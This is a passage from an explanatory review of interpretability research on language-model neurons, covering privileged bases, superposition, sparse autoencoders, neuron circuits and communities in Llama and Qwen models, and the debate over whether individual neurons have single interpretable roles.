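One reason to expect such a relationship is that the feed-forward part of a layer applies its non-linear function to each hidden unit separately. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (2, −1) into (2, 0). Rotating (2, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (2.12, 0.71), which ReLU leaves unchanged because both numbers are positive. Rotating back then gives (2, −1) instead of (2, 0).

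Rotating the hidden units changes what the model computes, but reordering them does not. Researchers call such units a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it possible for training to give a feature its own unit, but doesn't guarantee it.

The argument is weaker for the outputs of layers, because the other parts of the model read and write them through matrices. An engineer could rotate the whole residual stream by building the rotation into every matrix that writes to it and the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it. In many current models, with some adjustments to the normalization steps, the final output would be the same. Normalization and training may still make some dimensions unusual, but they give little reason to expect a single dimension to represent a concept such as past tense.

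Many of the studies described earlier, including those by Durrani, Torroba Hennigen, Antverg, Fan and their colleagues, ranked dimensions of layer outputs. The neurons they ranked highest may be useful inputs for a probe without being natural parts of the model. There is a stronger case that the sentiment and tense neurons from 2017 and 2018 are natural parts, because an LSTM also applies non-linear functions to each unit separately.

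### More features than neurons

Even in a privileged basis, a model may not have enough neurons to give every feature its own. Suppose it has two neurons and needs to represent past tense, French text and computer code. It could assign them three directions 120 degrees apart:

- past tense: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- code: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can detect a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. If only French is present, the result is 1 for French and −0.5 for the other two, so a threshold at 0 gives the right answer. If all three features are present, their vectors add up to zero and the information is lost. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

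Storing more features than there are neurons in this way is called superposition. It makes both neurons polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. Neuron 1 responds to all three features, and neuron 2 responds to French and code with opposite signs. No rotation can give each feature its own coordinate, because there are three features and only two coordinates.

However, polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. The rotated neurons in the earlier example each respond to both tense and questions, even though there are no more features than neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this case and two others, in which the model represents features non-linearly or represents combinations without having separate features.

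Superposition may occur in one part of a model and not in another. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 hidden units, which all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 units per dimension, so their output directions can't all be perpendicular, even if each unit has a single clear meaning.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that the residual stream has something like superposition but the hidden units do not. Linsefors reasons that the residual stream needs compression more, that superposition everywhere would create too much interference between features, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. If this is right, ranking hidden units makes more sense than ranking dimensions of a layer's output.

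### Sparse autoencoders and the case against neurons

The main alternative is to look for directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, converts an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations f:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here g is a non-linear function, and training sets the matrix W_enc and the offsets b_pre and b_enc. A second matrix maps f to an approximation of x. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most features at zero. In the example with two neurons, an SAE with three features could in principle recover past tense, French and code separately. The rotation argument is a weaker objection to SAEs, because a rotation preserves distances, so an SAE can reconstruct a rotated layer equally well with the same features.

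Researchers from Anthropic and Harvard wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread (2022), an online series of interpretability papers, that some neurons correspond to clean features but that this seemed rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper in the same series, concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". In the small language model it examined, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

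On this view, understanding a model requires finding its real components before studying how they interact. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) gives some evidence from an image model whose neurons researchers had already studied closely. SAEs revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps among the known ones, and they split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. A ranked list of neurons would not include a curve detector that had no neuron of its own.

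SAEs have problems too. They reconstruct the model's activity imperfectly, leaving part of it in an unexplained error term. One concept can split into several narrow features, or a general feature can stay inactive where a more specific one activates instead. As mentioned earlier, SAE features from trained models and models with random weights can get similar interpretability scores.

### Circuits made of neurons

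A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits need SAE features. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, in which Llama-3.1-8B should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They measured the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the verb with the wrong number.

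The researchers ranked units by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top ones on 40 new pairs. To test a circuit, they set all the other units of the same kind to their average values and computed

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit intact − score with no units intact) / (score of the full model − score with no units intact)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's activations set to their averages and the rest of the model left intact, so a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0.

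Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of dimensions of the feed-forward part's output. Arora and colleagues suspect this is because only the hidden units form a privileged basis. The comparison supports the theoretical argument for preferring hidden units, at least on this task.

How neurons compared with SAEs depended on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP, a form of relevance propagation, closed the gap, with about 200 neurons giving nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Hidden units also did well when the researchers ranked them without using matched pairs, and results for two Gemma 2 models were similar.

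The tests used short, formulaic sentences and one published set of SAEs per model family. They also counted a neuron separately at each token, so 200 units may include fewer than 200 different neurons. Even so, they show that researchers shouldn't assume SAEs give smaller circuits than neurons do without testing both.

Attribution can rank a few hundred useful neurons at the top of a list, which is encouraging. But the test applies to the whole set, and a list of the top ten would leave out most of the circuit. The neurons in a small circuit also may not have clear meanings.

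Arora and colleagues' second experiment dealt with meaning, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution and sorted 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the groups' supposed roles. Because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions, these neurons make the model's computation look simpler than the full 257 would.

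Scaling one neuron alone, from the group for saying a capital, could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL where changing a single unit changed the answer as predicted, so this is an important counterexample, though it doesn't show how common such neurons are.

### Groups of neurons found without labels

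*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* covers a much wider range of text. On each of ten million prompts, the researchers scored every hidden unit in Llama-3.1-8B by

|activation × gradient of the log probability of the predicted token|

They kept the top five units in each layer, linked those that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and called the resulting groups communities.

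They then tested on other prompts whether each community was necessary and sufficient, as defined earlier, changing units only at the last token. To pass, a community's layers also had to matter: removing nearly all the units in those layers, including the community, had to change the prediction. In this test and the sufficiency test, the researchers left active a few units that are important on many prompts.

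Communities of at most 128 neurons in total across all layers explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts, though not necessarily the whole prediction. The figure fell to 8.7% when the same community had to explain at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to explain at least 12. Communities of at most 16 neurons still explained at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

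Some of these passes are due to chance, because the search tries thousands of communities and many combinations of layers. In a smaller run, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities while preserving each community's size and layers. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. So the real groupings matter, but arbitrary groupings account for a noticeable part of the headline figure.

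The choice of score also mattered. Communities built from activation size alone covered only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled communities. This suggests that activation size is a poor guide to which neurons work together. It isn't a direct test of neuron rankings for a labelled concept, because those compare activations between classes.

The six neurons in the community for vowel-initial words after "an", described earlier, are difficult to rank because the order depends on the test. KL divergence measures how much the model's prediction changes, and is 0 if nothing changes. With all six neurons removed, the divergence was 4.56. Restoring only one neuron, in layer 14, reduced it to 0.68, so that neuron alone can prevent much of the change. Yet removing just that neuron, or any other single member, left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with all six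 in place. The layer 14 neuron would therefore rank first by the effect of restoring it alone, but no higher than the others by the effect of removing it.

This kind of redundancy also appeared in other ablation studies and among the correlated hallucination neurons, but not every community of neurons has it. In a community that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Researchers can't tell from a ranked list whether neurons are redundant unless they also test them in groups.

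The remaining 90% of prompts are a reason not to generalize from the successful cases, many of which involve common phrases such as "each other". But they don't show that most computation involves too many neurons to analyse. The method examined only the last token and put each neuron in only one group at a time, so it may have missed many other communities.

### How many neurons have one main job

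Nick Cammarata, who helped produce the GPT-4 descriptions of GPT-2 neurons, has since become much more optimistic about neurons as units of analysis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Some neurons that seem to combine unrelated concepts first detected one pattern and then grew to detect related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

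The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share. Cammarata also reports that improving InceptionV1's architecture, without changing its size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. If so, a shortage of neurons did not make that layer hard to understand.

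Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron could have unrelated jobs at its two poles and both would still count toward the 90%. Rankings that ignore the sign would treat the two jobs as one. The estimate depends on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis, and its percentages come from preliminary audits.

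*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in roughly the top or bottom 3% of their range. Scores that compare average activations may therefore give too much weight to values that have little effect on the model's predictions.

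Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test because a description that is too broad would also exclude most random text. A harder test was to replace a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from switching the neuron off as the best possible replacement would.

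A larger model can need a smaller share of its neurons on each token but more neurons in total, which complicates the sparsity result. The LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, single-block models.

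These large numbers are consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons. A subject-verb circuit only has to account for the model's preference for "are" over "is", so neurons that help both verbs equally can be held at their average activations. Preserving the complete prediction takes many more neurons, because it also requires the ones that make either verb likely in the first place.

A neuron can also have a clearer effect on the output than its inputs suggest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" on two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the text that activates the unit doesn't mention the name. In the paper's samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once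 in about 1% of cases or fewer.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Individual neurons can thus be interpretable even when the fact is spread across many of them, and editing the fact would require changing more than the top-ranked neuron.

### Assigning concepts to ranges

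Many neurons are polysemantic, and another proposal is to separate each neuron's concepts by activation level. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026), which introduced a method called NeuronLens, found that even neurons strongly associated with one concept also respond to others. A neuron's activations for each concept tended to follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with little overlap between concepts. The paper therefore suggests interpreting and changing a neuron only within the range of activations associated with the chosen concept.

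Suppose a neuron's activation is usually near 3 on past-tense verbs, near 1 on French text and near 0 on everything else. Setting the activation to zero everywhere would affect both concepts, but setting it to zero only when it is between 2.5 and 3.5 would mostly affect past tense. A ranked list of neurons for a concept would need to give an activation range for each neuron, and the same neuron could appear on several lists.

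Separate ranges don't establish that the neuron is a natural unit, though. A neuron that adds 3 for past tense and 1 for French would take the values 0, 1, 3 and 4, depending on which features are present. The ranges would be separate even though the neuron is a mixture of two directions. The range around 3 would also miss past-tense verbs in French text, where the value is 4.

A range that separates two chosen concepts may also contain many other words, so tests on ordinary text are as important for ranges as for whole neurons.

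### What the two sides disagree about

One disagreement is about whether models store unrelated features in combinations of hidden units, which is called superposition. If they do, later layers should read those combinations to recover the features. Cammarata revisited a well-known example from 2019, in which an image model seemed to store a car feature across neurons for dogs, and found that nothing later in the model read the combination. Evidence that later layers do read such combinations, especially in language models, would support superposition. So far the two sides have mostly studied different models, and finding interpretable neurons in InceptionV1, an image model, can't settle the question for language models.

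Another factual question is how many neurons would be found to have a single job if people other than the proponents labelled them. *Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His estimate does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what most neurons respond to is much less than knowing how they work together.

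Some of the dispute is about what the units will be used for. SAEs aim to give each feature a separate component, even though this means replacing the model's activations with an approximation. Neurons are already part of the model and need no extra training, and they may be enough for a detector or a quick experiment. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Both results can hold whether or not superposition is common.

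*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one of the original reasons for studying the inner workings of language models was to discover unexpected behaviour. A small average error on ordinary text is weak reassurance for that purpose, because a 2.9% overall rise in error could come entirely from 1% of tokens whose error nearly quadruples. Those tokens might be the ones an auditor most needs to understand.
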